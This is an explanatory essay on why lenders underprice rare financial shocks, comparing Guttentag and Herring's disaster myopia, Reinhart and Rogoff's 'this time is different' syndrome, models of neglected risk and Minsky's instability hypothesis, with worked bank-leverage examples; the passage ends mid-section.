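# Disaster myopia and "this time is different" beliefs in financial markets

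## Why rare financial shocks are hard to price

Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare, very damaging shocks, and it grows with the time since the last one. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) used the idea to explain why large banks had lent so much abroad that a default by any one of several countries could have caused catastrophic losses. A related idea is the belief that "this time is different", meaning that new conditions make past crises irrelevant. *This Time Is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009) traced that belief through a long history of financial crises. Both ideas address why banks often lend shortly before a crisis on terms that look far too generous afterwards, even though crises recur and do great damage.

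### How a bank earns a spread and how it fails

A bank borrows from depositors at a low interest rate and lends at a higher one. Take a bank with $100 of loans, $90 of deposits and $10 of capital, which is the owners' own money. If it earns 5% on the loans and pays 2% on the deposits, it keeps $3.20 a year. After wages, premises and ordinary bad loans, its profit is perhaps $1.40. Real banks have similar figures. The US deposit insurer, the FDIC (2026), reported that American banks had a net interest margin (interest earned minus interest paid, relative to assets) of 3.32% and a return on assets of 1.37% in the second quarter of 2026. State-chartered banks in Wisconsin had a capital ratio of 10.64% that September, as WisBusiness reported in *DFI* (2026).

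A bank with $100 of assets and $90 of debts has $10 of capital, the owners' stake, to absorb losses. If borrowers fail to repay $4, the stake falls to $6 and depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay $12, the bank has $88 of assets against $90 of debts and is insolvent. The owners lose their entire $10, which took about seven years to earn at $1.40 a year.

Leverage is the size of a firm's assets or debts relative to its own capital. The bank above has assets worth ten times its capital. With $5 of capital and $95 of deposits, the multiple would be twenty and the owners' yearly return would rise from 14% to about 26%, but a loss of little more than 5% of its assets would make the bank insolvent. Leverage can rise gradually while business is good. In the first quarter of 2026, American banks' earnings rose, but their capital ratios slipped because their balance sheets grew faster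 than their capital, according to American Banker's *Bank earnings rise in Q1, though margins tightened* (2026).

In December 1982, four months after a debt crisis broke out in Latin America, the nine largest US international banks had lent 48.8% of their capital to Brazil and another 45.2% to Mexico. A total loss on those loans, though an extreme case, would have wiped out nearly all of their capital. A bank can also fail when depositors and other short-term lenders rush to withdraw their money. Continental Illinois, which failed in 1984, had financed 82.5% of its long-term assets with money that lenders could withdraw quickly.

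Lenders charge for such dangers through a credit spread, the extra interest a risky borrower pays over a safe one. If a government borrows at 3% and a company at 5%, the spread is two percentage points. If loans to similar companies lose 1.5% in an average year, 1.5 points of the spread cover those losses. The remaining half point is a risk premium, the extra return investors expect for bearing risk.

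Lenders can easily price ordinary losses because they occur every year and can be counted. A shock, in Guttentag and Herring's sense, happens very rarely and does great damage, as when a whole class of borrowers defaults at once. If a shock that destroys a fifth of a loan book comes once in twenty years, the lender needs to charge an extra 1 percentage point a year to break even, compared with 0.2 points if it comes once in a hundred years. That difference is large relative to a margin of about 3%, and the lender has to choose a figure after seeing at most one or two such events.

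A stress test calculates how a bank would fare in a specified bad scenario. This avoids part of the difficulty, because the calculation doesn't require a probability for the scenario. If the bank has $100 of loans and $10 of capital, loan losses of 8% leave it with $2 of capital, and losses of 12% leave it $2 short of covering its losses. But someone has to choose the scenario, and a person who thinks 12% losses are impossible is unlikely to choose that one.

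### Risk and uncertainty

Following John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, Guttentag and Herring distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under pure risk, people know the probability of an event with complete confidence, while under pure uncertainty they have no idea how likely it is. Most situations fall somewhere in between, depending on two factors.

How well people can estimate an event's probability depends on two things. The first is how well they understand the mechanism that produces it. Nobody needs a record of past tosses to know that a fair coin lands heads half the time. The second is how often the event happens compared with how often the structure that produces it changes. Guttentag and Herring give the example of a flood plain that floods once every twenty-five years on average. If the land and the climate stay the same, several hundred years of records will contain a dozen or more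 floods, enough to give a good estimate. So although a flood is unlikely in any given year, it is close to pure risk, meaning risk with a known probability.

Economies offer no long record of crises under stable conditions. The rules, instruments and borrowers all change between one banking crisis and the next, so the structure that produced the last crisis has partly disappeared. If the structure changes every time a crisis occurs, past crises provide no evidence about the probability of another. The mechanism behind them is also poorly understood. Financial shocks are therefore closer to uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, than to measurable risk.

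Even if the structure of the financial system were stable, there would be little evidence of how often rare shocks occur. Thirty years without a shock have a probability of 74% if the annual chance of one is 1 in 100, and 21% if it is 1 in 20. Such a period is therefore only about three and a half times as likely under the lower figure, yet the fair price of insurance against the shock is five times as high under the higher one.

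The foreign bonds that Americans bought in the 1920s show that a decade of payment records can be a poor guide to default risk. There was no major default from 1920 to 1930, and only two of about 800 issues had any interruption in payments. By 1937, 84% of the bonds issued in those years were at least partly in default.

Guttentag and Herring doubt that the market penalizes lenders who misjudge the probability of a rare shock, and simple arithmetic supports them. A bank that adds a charge for the shock loses customers to a rival that adds none. If the true chance of the shock is one in a hundred in any year, the rival has about three chances in four of getting through thirty years unharmed, and the careful bank may have left the business by then.

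Loan spreads give some evidence of what lenders believed. The economist Sebastian Edwards, whose work Guttentag and Herring cite, used the spreads on bank loans to five Latin American countries to infer the probabilities of default that lenders perceived between 1976 and 1980. The perceived probability fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, rose slightly for Brazil, and rose significantly only for Venezuela. All five countries had payment difficulties in the 1980s. This pattern is suggestive, but spreads are an imperfect measure of belief because a thin spread may also reflect fierce competition or the hope of a government rescue. A very unlikely shock can still occur, so, as Guttentag and Herring concede, nobody can prove that a bank took excessive risk with a shock of unknown probability, even after the shock has happened.

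### Reinhart and Rogoff's long record

Researchers can remedy a short record by collecting older data. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff assembled data on sixty-six countries, covering banking crises from 1800 onwards and some other kinds of crisis, such as the debasement of coinage, from centuries earlier. They date a banking crisis by either a run that leads to the closure, merger or state takeover of at least one institution or, without a run, the failure or large-scale rescue of an important institution that starts a string of similar failures or rescues. They admit that this method can date a crisis too late, since trouble usually begins well before a bank closes, or too early, since the worst may be still to come.

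Reinhart and Rogoff (2008), in *Banking Crises*, counted 12 banking crises in the United Kingdom, 13 in the United States and 15 in France, or roughly one every fourteen to seventeen years in the world's financial centres. The count includes milder episodes of distress as well as general collapses, so it does not show how often crises on the scale of the 1930s or 2008 occur. Still, it casts doubt on the belief that rich countries had left banking crises behind, and the incidence was similar in rich and poor countries. Systemic crises typically followed rapid rises in asset prices, large inflows of foreign capital and credit booms. In the three years after a banking crisis, central government debt rose by 86% on average.

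Reinhart and Rogoff use the term "this time is different" syndrome for the firm belief during a boom that "crises do not happen to us, here and now". People think they have learned from past mistakes and that the old rules for valuing assets no longer apply. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *This Time Is Different* (2009), Reinhart explained that the title is ironic and called the phrase a "mantra".

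The reasons for believing that "this time is different" vary with the period. In the 1920s lenders believed there would never be another world war. In the 1970s commodity prices were strong, and large banks were supposed to watch their borrowers more closely than scattered bondholders had between the wars. Asian countries in the mid-1990s had high savings and cautious budgets. Americans before 2007 could point to globalisation, better monetary policy and the packaging of loans into tradable securities. *Causes of Financial Crises Past and Present* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012) describes how the belief develops. An innovation appears, early investors earn extraordinary returns, banks stretch their balance sheets to avoid missing out, and a generation of market participants concludes that risk is under control. When asset prices stop rising, the losses fall on firms whose leverage made sense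 only if prices kept rising.

Reinhart and Rogoff chose these stories because they ended badly. A fair test of the syndrome would also include booms in which people said the same things and no crash followed. Some claims of this kind have been right. France defaulted on its foreign debt eight times between 1500 and 1800 and has not done so since, so a lender who said in 1850 that France had changed would have been correct. Reinhart and Rogoff's own data contain another case. Banking crises were scarce from the late 1940s to the early 1970s, which they attribute partly to tight domestic controls on finance and limits on the movement of capital. An essay in Books and Ideas makes a related complaint that the book is a "timeless chronicle of human nature" in which the car and the computer appear only as passing investor fads. The complaint has some force, because a history that treats every innovation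 as an excuse can't help anyone recognise one that does lower the danger.

### Fading probabilities and claimed exemptions

People often use the same name for two different mistakes. One household on a flood plain stops buying insurance because, after thirty years without a flood, it has forgotten how likely one is. Its neighbour remembers the last flood well but drops its insurance because there is now a dam upstream. The neighbour thinks the old probability was right but no longer applies.

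Reminders of past crises might correct disaster myopia, but they don't correct the belief that "this time is different", which has to be tested by examining the reasons given for it. Memories take time to fade, whereas this belief can take hold soon after a crisis. In the early 1990s, foreign money poured back into Latin America when the region had only just emerged from a decade of default, too recently for investors to have forgotten it. According to Reinhart and Rogoff, the argument was that the new debts were bonds, spread over so many holders that renegotiation would be nearly impossible and governments would hesitate to default. In the 1970s, the debts had been considered safe because they were bank loans. Mexico's collapse came in December 1994, and Argentina defaulted on more than $95 billion in 2001.

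Fading memory and the belief that the present is exempt from past dangers often occur together. Guttentag and Herring write that by the 1970s, four decades had passed since the last wave of defaults by countries, and most of the bankers who remembered it had gone. They add that the world economy had changed, for instance through the creation of the International Monetary Fund, which made the 1930s easy to dismiss. Uncertainty especially encourages the belief in an exemption, since in a changing economy people can always find some new reason to think the old dangers no longer apply.

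Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Neglected Risks*, use a small model to show that not every fall in an estimate is a mistake. If an investor starts with a 20% probability of a bad outcome and gives that belief the weight of one observation, three pieces of good news lower the probability to 0.2/(1 + 3), or 5%, under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. A biased investor gives too much weight to whichever outcome the recent news has made more likely, and so multiplies the odds of the bad outcome by a further factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.02/(3.8 + 0.02), or about half of one percent. Both investors have reason to become more confident, but the biased one becomes too confident. Gennaioli and colleagues call this excessive fade a form of "this time is different" syndrome, although no investor in the model argues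 that anything has changed.

### Four views

Four explanations of cheap risk before crises compete.

- **The disaster-myopia view** is that people forget. As the last shock recedes, lenders judge the next one by how easily examples come to mind and end by treating its probability as zero.
- **Minsky's view**, after the American economist Hyman Minsky, is that calm changes balance sheets. Firms that have done well take on more debt and keep a smaller safety margin, so the danger itself grows, whatever anyone remembers.
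- **The learning view** is that calm is fair evidence. Lenders who lowered their estimates during the Great Moderation, the steady decades before 2007, may have reasoned well and been unlucky.
- **The incentive view** is that ignoring the risk pays. Bankers may see the danger clearly and lend anyway, because bonuses arrive every year and someone else will bear much of the loss.

These explanations differ on what people believed before a crisis. The disaster-myopia and learning views require lenders who sincerely thought the danger was small. The incentive view does not, and Minsky's view is compatible with either case. The explanations also differ on whether calm predicts trouble. It should if lenders forget past crises or build up debt. Under the learning view, a quiet period should on average be followed by more quiet, and under the incentive view, trouble should depend on pay and guarantees.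 Finally, the explanations differ on whether regulators do better than bankers. They should if the problem is incentives, because supervisors earn no bonus on loans, but not if the problem is forgetting, because supervisors can forget the last crisis as easily as anyone else.

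## The view that lenders forget

Economic theory usually assumes that people's estimates settle near the truth, because those who get them wrong lose money. When shocks are rare, that correction may take decades, so Guttentag and Herring turned to psychology to explain how lenders judge such shocks. In a 1984 paper they had argued that a financial system becomes more fragile the longer it goes without a major shock, and their 1986 essay applied the argument to international banks.

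### Two rules of thumb

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, since common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But ease of recall also depends on things that have little to do with probability, such as how recently an example occurred. In ten experiments with 1,500 people, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose work Guttentag and Herring cite, found that participants relied on this habit even when they could have worked out the probability. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed 3,000 homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes and found the same bias in their insurance decisions.

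The threshold heuristic is the habit of treating any probability below some low level as zero. It saves attention. A bank's directors cannot discuss every possible disaster, so they drop the least likely ones from the agenda. Kunreuther's survey found evidence of this habit too.

An example with invented numbers shows how fading memory combines with ignoring small risks. A shock has a 4% chance of happening each year and destroys 30% of a loan book when it does. A lender who has just lived through one knows this and charges 1.2 percentage points a year for the risk. If the lender's estimate of that chance then halves every ten years, the charge falls to 0.6 points after ten years and 0.3 points after twenty, when the estimate reaches 1%. If the lender ignores any chance below 1%, the charge then drops to zero. Fading memory alone would have left a small charge for a long time.

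Lending grows as the estimated risk of a shock shrinks. A bank that limits its expected yearly loss from the shock to a fixed share of its capital can double its lending each time its estimate halves, and there is no limit once the estimate reaches zero. The bank also sees less reason to hold capital. Both changes reduce its safety margin. If most banks behave this way, a shock that would have ruined a few soon after the last crisis may ruin many thirty years later.

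Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, applied the theory to the crisis that began in 2007 in *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009). He noted that the crises of October 1987, August 1998 and 2007 came roughly a decade apart, and suggested that ten years might be the threshold for risk managers. Two intervals are too few to establish that. His remarks on computer models carry more weight, because they describe forgetting that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Banks fitted their risk models to large amounts of recent data, and the recent past had been unusually calm. British banks had to simulate a once-in-25-years stress. The worst result for economic growth in the 25 years before 2007 was a fall of 1.4%, while the average one-in-25-year result over the full historical record was a fall of 3.8%. Haldane also priced insurance against a halving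 of British share prices. Data from 1998 to 2007 alone gave a price nearly 90% below the one based on the long record. Treating the long-record price as correct assumes that the distant past still applies, which someone who believed the economy had changed would dispute.

### Why lenders do not check

A lender who suspected that memory was unreliable could pay for research, but Guttentag and Herring argue that the conditions that encourage disaster myopia also remove the reasons to pay for it.

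One of these conditions is lenders' belief that they can get out quickly. In the 1970s banks made short-term loans to foreign governments and firms so that they could withdraw if trouble appeared. Citibank explained in its 1981 annual report that shorter maturities let it adjust as a country's politics or balance of payments changed. This can work for a single bank that knows more than the others, but not for all of them, because a debtor country rarely has the cash to repay much of its debt at short notice. If many banks ask for their money at once, the country stops paying, and even short-term loans remain unpaid long after they are due.

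Banks relied on the same escape route when they lent to each other. Just before the run on Continental Illinois in 1984, 66 banks had claims on it larger than their own capital, and another 113 had claims worth between half and all of their capital. A rumour of bankruptcy spread on May 8. Nine days later the US authorities guaranteed the claims of all depositors and general creditors, but the run continued. Other banks told Guttentag and Herring that they would not lend because the guarantee lacked sufficient legal safeguards.

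Banks also had poor information. They routinely lent without adequate figures for a country's total foreign debt, and data on reserves and trade arrived late. They had particular trouble judging the chance that several large borrowers would fail together. Poor information is partly a cause and partly a result of disaster myopia, since a lender who thinks a danger is negligible won't pay to measure it.

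Pay tied to short-term results and the expectation of a government rescue also discourage research. Guttentag and Herring acknowledge that either could lead even a banker with accurate estimates to take too much risk.

### How careful lenders lose business

Even a lender who remembers the last crisis has to compete with those who don't. A careful bank needs to add 1.2 percentage points to its annual loan rate to cover a shock that comes once in 25 years and costs 30% of its loan book. A rival who ignores the shock can undercut it by that much, and has about a 66% chance (0.96 to the tenth power) of going ten years without a shock.

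If the careful bank keeps its rate, its borrowers leave. If it matches the rival's rate, its owners earn less than the rival's. Suppose each bank has $100 of loans, $10 of capital and a profit of $1.40 a year before setting anything aside for the shock. The careful bank sets aside $1.20, which leaves 20 cents, a 2% return on its owners' capital. The rival sets aside nothing, so its owners earn 14%.

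Shareholders comparing the two banks after ten years without a shock would see only that one had earned seven times as much as the other. They would have had no warning from a few early failures, because the shock hits every lender to the same class of borrower at once. In about two decades out of three, all the visible evidence would favour the careless banks.

Competition of this kind was strong before 1982. Between 1973 and 1980, an average of 66 institutions a year entered the market for international bank loans for the first time. In a survey by the Group of 30, an international body of bankers and economists, 70% of respondents said that aggressive pricing by newcomers was a very important source of pressure on spreads.

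Competition also helps to explain why capital falls. If the bank's profit drops from $1.40 to 70 cents, the return on its $10 of capital drops from 14% to 7%. By replacing half of that capital with deposits that cost 2%, it can raise the return to 12%. Once several banks have done this, the others can cite thin capital as normal practice. Not every banker has to be myopic for this to happen, and it doesn't show that any of them were, because a rival who saw the danger and chose to ignore it could undercut the others just as easily.

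### Lending to governments before 1982

Cross-border lending has typically gone through long periods of small losses followed by short periods of enormous ones. The foreign bonds that Americans bought in the 1920s followed this pattern, but it is much older. In the fourteenth century Edward III of England ruined three great Florentine banks, the Bardi, the Peruzzi and the Acciaiuoli, by failing to repay them. The Medici knew the danger and forbade loans to rulers in the agreements that set up their branches. They then made exceptions, lent heavily to Edward IV of England and Charles the Bold of Burgundy, and suffered defaults that contributed to the bank's decline. Temptation may explain the Medici's losses more than forgetting does, since the bank had its rule in writing.

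Guttentag and Herring's main case is the lending of the 1970s. The danger was what they call a transfer shock, in which foreign borrowers can't or won't convert their own currency into the currency they owe. A Mexican company might earn plenty of pesos and still fail to pay a dollar loan because the country had run short of dollars. All the loans to one country could therefore fail together. American law limited how much a national bank could lend to any one borrower, and until 1982 the limit was 10% of the bank's capital. But the law treated borrowers in the same foreign country as separate if each had its own means of repayment in local currency and a business use for the loan.

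By the end of 1982, the nine largest US international banks had combined claims on Brazil and Mexico equal to 94% of their capital. Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their equity to five countries that were struggling to pay: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia. Three of the eight had lent more than twice their equity. Large exposures alone do not prove misjudgment. The same nine banks had larger claims on Japan (73.3% of capital) and the United Kingdom (55.2%), neither of which defaulted, than on either Brazil or Mexico.

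The losses that banks could see were reassuringly low. From 1971 to 1980 Citibank lost an average of 0.29% a year on its foreign loans and 0.70% on its domestic ones. The figures came from Jack Guenther, a senior vice-president at Citibank, who argued in the *ABA Banking Journal* in June 1981 that no global debt crisis was looming. Guttentag and Herring argued the opposite in the same debate, and the crisis broke fourteen months later. Guenther's figures were a fair record of ordinary losses, but ten years is too short to include a shock that comes once in 25. Adding the 1.2 points from the example above would bring the yearly cost of foreign lending to 1.49%, about twice the domestic figure.

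Sebastian Edwards's estimates from loan spreads come closest to showing what lenders believed. Perceived risk fell for three of his five Latin American countries in the late 1970s, when Guttentag and Herring think the true risk was probably rising. Banks reset the interest on most of these loans every three to six months, so borrowers paid more when market rates rose. This protected the banks against changes in interest rates but increased the danger that borrowers could not pay. Perceived risk rose for the other two countries, however, so the estimates only partly fit the theory.

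One detail in the essay fits poorly with the view that lenders forget. In early 1982 a large Japanese bank gave Guttentag and Herring its lending quotas and actual exposures by country. The five largest quotas were for the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. The five largest exposures were to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada. Guttentag and Herring use the lists to show that banks can lend only where someone wants to borrow. But the lists suggest that the bank had a sensible view of where its money would be safest and lent elsewhere. If its managers had simply forgotten the danger, Mexico and Brazil might have ranked higher among the quotas.

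### Why bad news did not stop the lending

Signs of trouble were visible well before August 1982. Guttentag and Herring had written in May 1980 that the chance of a credit shock seemed to be rising. The International Monetary Fund later found that bank loans to every non-oil developing country that had to restructure its bank debt between 1978 and late 1983 had first grown very rapidly. Much of the increase was new short-term lending just before the crisis. Some of it financed capital flight from the borrowing countries, which the large banks could have noticed because residents were depositing the money with them.

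Guttentag and Herring attribute the delay to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information casts doubt on their past decisions. People protect their self-esteem by ignoring the information, rejecting it or changing some other belief so that the old decision still looks right. A banker who has lent half the bank's capital to one country has a strong reason to do this. Disaster myopia lets exposure build up as memories of disaster fade, and the size of the exposure then makes it harder for bankers to admit the danger.

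Their essay also describes a second motive that could produce the same behaviour without self-deception. A bank that stands to lose 45% of its capital may sensibly lend a little more to keep the borrower paying, a situation Guttentag and Herring compare to quicksand. Lending that speeds up just before a default is therefore weak evidence of dissonance unless one can distinguish new bets from attempts to rescue old loans.

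Near misses, events that could have been disasters but did little harm, also fit the theory poorly. Franklin National, First Pennsylvania, SeaFirst and Continental Illinois all suffered funding crises within about a decade. If vivid examples raise people's estimates of risk, these should have frightened other banks. Yet between 1981 and 1984 the largest American banks reduced their dependence on funding that creditors could quickly withdraw, but by less than a tenth. Smaller banks, which already depended on it much less, reduced theirs by about a third. Guttentag and Herring argue that the large banks responded so little because none of the failures spread to other banks. Large banks may also have expected the government to protect their creditors, as it had at Continental.

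### Formal models of neglect

Guttentag and Herring described their theory in words. Later economists built formal models in which investors overlook risks, and these models predict more precisely when the neglect begins and how it ends.

In *Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2011) model investors who want more perfectly safe securities than they can find. Banks respond by carving apparently safe securities out of risky assets. The model has three possible futures: growth, a downturn and a recession, in decreasing order of probability. Investors consider only the two most likely.

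Suppose a pool of mortgages will pay $120 if the economy grows, $80 in a downturn and $50 in a recession. The pool can back only $50 of safe claims, because that is all it will pay in a recession. Investors who overlook the recession will accept $80 of claims as safe, and if a recession comes, they will receive 62.5 cents for each dollar promised.

Now suppose the probability of growth is 82%, of a downturn 10% and of a recession 8%. Bad news then arrives that had a 50% chance of appearing if growth was coming, 52% if a downturn was coming and 70% if a recession was coming. The correct probability of a recession rises only from 8% to about 11%. But a recession is now more likely than a downturn, so investors start to think of the recession and stop thinking of the downturn. Their estimate of the probability of a recession jumps from zero to 12%. They realize that their securities were never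 safe, sell them and buy government bonds.

The model uses a precise form of the threshold heuristic, in which people ignore the least likely future. In the model, this neglect leads to too many supposedly safe securities, and a small piece of bad news can make their price collapse even if nobody has borrowed to buy them. Gennaioli and colleagues give the example of American mortgage securities in the early 1990s. Banks had designed them to withstand early repayment by homeowners as long as past patterns held. The Federal Reserve then cut interest rates sharply, homeowners repaid at an unprecedented pace, and even the best-protected securities fell in price. The time since the last disaster matters in this model only if a long calm has made investors rank a recession as the least likely future.

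In Guttentag and Herring's theory, lenders forget merely because time passes. In the 2015 model by Gennaioli and colleagues, good news makes investors too confident, but their estimates remain correct if no news arrives. Thirty uneventful years would therefore produce severe myopia in Guttentag and Herring's theory and none in the 2015 model, unless investors took each quiet year as good news.

The 2015 model can also explain slow reactions without appealing to self-esteem. Suppose an investor with the most extreme form of the bias initially puts the probability of a bad outcome at 20%, then sees three pieces of good news. If bad news then arrives less than once for every 19 pieces of good news, the investor ignores it and considers the debt perfectly safe. If it arrives more often, the investor treats the bad outcome as certain. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that this may be why American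 investors reacted little to the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008 and panicked only after Lehman Brothers failed.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, turned the same psychology into a general formula for forecasts. They illustrate the bias with hair colour. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1% of people worldwide, so red hair comes to mind when people think of the Irish and they overestimate how common it is. In the same way, people who hear good economic news think too much about the outcomes that the news has made more likely. If F₀ is the correct forecast before the news and F₁ the correct forecast after it, the biased forecast is

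F₁ + θ(F₁ − F₀)

where θ measures the strength of the bias and is zero for a rational forecaster. Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ at 0.91 from professional forecasts of the credit spread on American corporate bonds between 1999 and 2014. With that value, news that should raise a growth forecast from 2% to 3% raises it to 3.91%. They advise caution about the estimate because the data cover only about 60 quarters, and those quarters include one enormous crisis.

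A small error in investors' forecast of the average outcome can produce a large error in their estimate of the probability of disaster. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and a disaster is an outcome more than two standard deviations below the average. Its probability is 2.275%, or about 1 in 44. If investors are too optimistic about the average by one standard deviation, they put the probability at 0.135%, or about 1 in 740. In a steady economy the standard deviation is small, so slight over-optimism is enough to cause this error. Calm can therefore lead investors to neglect disasters even if they all remember the last one.

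But the optimism in this model doesn't last long. It depends on the latest news, which is neither good nor bad on average, so the error tends to disappear in the next period. The model can therefore explain why a boom may end when good news merely stops coming. Unlike Guttentag and Herring's theory, its basic formula can't explain confidence that builds over four decades, although Bordalo and colleagues note that people might compare the present with a more distant past.

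*Real Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) puts these expectations into a standard model of the business cycle and uses the forecast errors of managers at listed American firms to set the strength of the bias. In the April 2024 draft, moderate negative shocks were then enough to produce a rise in credit spreads as large as that of 2007–9. This is good evidence that realistic overreaction can have large effects, but only indirect support for the view that lenders forget, because the managers' errors come from reading too much into recent news.

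### Diagnosis by symptoms

The main objection to disaster myopia is that nobody can test it decisively, because the true probability of a rare economic shock is unknown, even after one has struck. Guttentag and Herring concede that a definitive test is probably impossible. They compare the problem to medicine, where doctors recognised many diseases by their symptoms long before they knew the causes.

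The symptom they stress most is a bank's ignorance of its own exposure. A bank that has never added up what it would lose if Mexico stopped paying has probably not considered whether Mexico might. Another symptom is slowness to change its mind, since a lender that had studied the danger should respond faster when the evidence shifts. They also look for conditions that encourage disaster myopia, such as long gaps between shocks, good profits in the meantime and no reliable way to estimate the odds.

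These symptoms can have other causes. A banker who remembers the last crisis may still have little reason to measure the bank's exposure if he expects a rescue, or a new job before trouble arrives. The 1982 evidence therefore supports the claim that banks neglected the danger more strongly than the claim that fading memory was the reason.

To guard against hindsight, Guttentag and Herring also examined a danger that had not yet caused a crisis in their time. Large banks depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and apart from one episode in 1974, no run had spread from bank to bank since the 1930s. They couldn't show that such a run was likely, but they thought banks would not change their habits without one. In September 2008 Lehman's failure caused losses at a single money market fund, which investors had treated like a bank account. Investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from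 similar funds until the government guaranteed them, as Gennaioli and colleagues recount. The warning was a good one, but it included no date, and a run 22 years later is weak evidence of how likely one was in 1986.

Comparing loan officers within a single bank would distinguish forgetting from rival explanations better than either episode does. Officers who had lived through the last crisis and those who had not would share the same pay scheme and the same hope of rescue. If the veterans lent more cautiously on the same information, memory would be the natural explanation. Forgetting would be ruled out if both groups privately thought a crisis was likely and lent anyway.

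## Minsky's view that stability breeds instability

In Minsky's view, good years weaken firms' balance sheets even if nobody forgets the last crisis. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky 1992) summarizes the theory in eight pages without equations.

### How profits pay for debts

In Minsky's terms, profits "validate" debts. A firm that borrows to build a factory, for example, can repay the loan only if the factory earns roughly what the firm and its bank expected.

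Minsky took his account of profits from the economist Michał Kalecki. In its simplest version, workers spend all their wages and owners spend none of their profits. Suppose firms pay $80 in wages and buy $20 of new machines from one another. Workers spend their $80 on consumer goods, so total sales are $100, and firms have $20 left after paying wages. Profits therefore equal investment, and if investment falls to $10, profits fall to $10 too, whatever happens to wages. A government deficit adds to profits just as investment does.

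Firms repay old loans out of profits that new investment creates, and they invest today partly because they and their bankers expect others to keep investing. If investment slows, even firms that planned carefully can find themselves unable to repay their debts. Minsky thought that government intervention had made a collapse of profits like that of 1929–33 much less likely, though perhaps with more inflation as a result. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Minsky Crisis*, a rescue that cushions a crash also rewards the risky behaviour that led to it.

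Minsky called bankers "merchants of debt", who make money by inventing new kinds of loan and new ways to fund them. He wrote that when a businessman and a banker negotiate, the businessman is enthusiastic about the profit forecasts and the banker is sceptical of them. After many years in which nearly every loan is repaid, the banker has less and less evidence to support his scepticism.

### One borrower in three conditions

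Minsky sorted borrowers by whether their income covers the payments they owe. In hedge finance, income covers both interest and principal. For example, a firm with an income of 100 a year and a debt of 1,000 at 6% interest owes 60 a year in interest. If its contract also requires it to repay 30 of the principal each year, it owes 90 in total and can pay this from income with 10 left over.

Suppose the firm owes the same 1,000 as a one-year loan. It can still pay the 60 of interest, but it can't repay 1,000 out of an income of 100, so it has to renew the loan every year. This is speculative finance. The firm looks healthier than before, since it has 40 to spare each year instead of 10, but it now depends on whether lenders will renew the loan and at what interest rate.

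If that rate rises to 11%, the firm owes 110 in interest and has only 100. It borrows the missing 10, which raises its debt to 1,010 and the next year's interest to 111.10. After ten years it owes about 1,167 without having bought anything new. Minsky called this Ponzi finance, after Charles Ponzi, who paid early investors with later investors' money, although Minsky's term doesn't imply fraud.

The speculative firm becomes a Ponzi borrower if its interest rate rises above 10%. The same rise would not affect a hedge borrower with a fixed rate. A fall in income threatens both firms. The hedge borrower becomes speculative if its income drops below 90, and either firm becomes a Ponzi borrower if its income drops below 60.

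Minsky's 1992 paper describes governments with short-term debts, companies that issue commercial paper (short-term IOUs) and banks as "typically hedge units", but by his own definitions they are speculative. A bank with $90 of deposits and a profit of $1.40 a year can't repay its depositors from income. He probably meant to write "speculative", because the sentence comes right after he defines speculative finance and explains rolling over debt. If so, even a quiet economy has speculative finance at its centre, in the banks.

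### From stable to unstable finance

Minsky stated two "theorems" in the paper but proved neither. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing arrangements and unstable under others. If most firms are hedge borrowers, the economy tends to settle down after a disturbance. The more speculative and Ponzi borrowing there is, the more likely a disturbance is to grow. The second is that long prosperity moves an economy from the stable arrangements to the unstable ones.

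A boom may end when a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation. Speculative borrowers then become Ponzi borrowers, and the net worth of existing Ponzi borrowers quickly disappears. Firms short of cash sell assets, and asset prices may collapse. Minsky thought an economy could produce such cycles without an outside shock such as a war or harvest failure.

Tymoigne (2006), in *The Minskyan System, Part II*, quotes two reasons from Minsky's earlier work why careful borrowers leave hedge finance. First, when most firms borrow long-term, short-term money is plentiful and therefore cheap. If the firm above could borrow for one year at 4% instead of 6%, it would save 20 a year, a fifth of its income. Second, lenders and investors become less averse to risk in good times and accept narrower safety margins.

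Tymoigne describes how these margins shrink. Firms and banks each have a view of how much of a firm's expected profit it can safely promise to lenders, and the more cautious view sets the limit. Suppose both accept debt payments of 60% of profits, and firms that expect profits of 100 take on payments of 60. Because the firms all invest at once, profits turn out to be 120. Payments are then only 50% of profits, so everyone has been more prudent than they intended. Under the old limit, firms can add another 12 of payments. But many firms and banks now think the limit was too strict, and if they raise it to 70%, firms can add 24.

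Tymoigne calls this the paradox of leverage. It answers part of an objection by the economists Marc Lavoie and Mario Seccareccia, who argued that Minsky had wrongly applied reasoning about one firm to a whole economy. When a single firm borrows more, its debt rises relative to its profits, but if all firms borrow to invest, profits rise too and the ratio may not change. Tymoigne replies that Minsky knew this, and that the good results tempt firms to go further. But he concedes that the weakening isn't automatic, because it depends on what drives growth and how much firms already owe. The second theorem therefore describes a tendency that may not appear in a given boom. The theory is also harder to test, because debt ratios can look steady or even improve while borrowers become bolder.

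### Fragility without forgetting

Minsky himself thought forgetting played a part, writing in a 1975 book that "success breeds daring, and over time the memory of past disaster is eroded". On that reading, his theory includes disaster myopia and adds an account of debt. However, the debt mechanism can work without forgetting, as an example with invented numbers shows.

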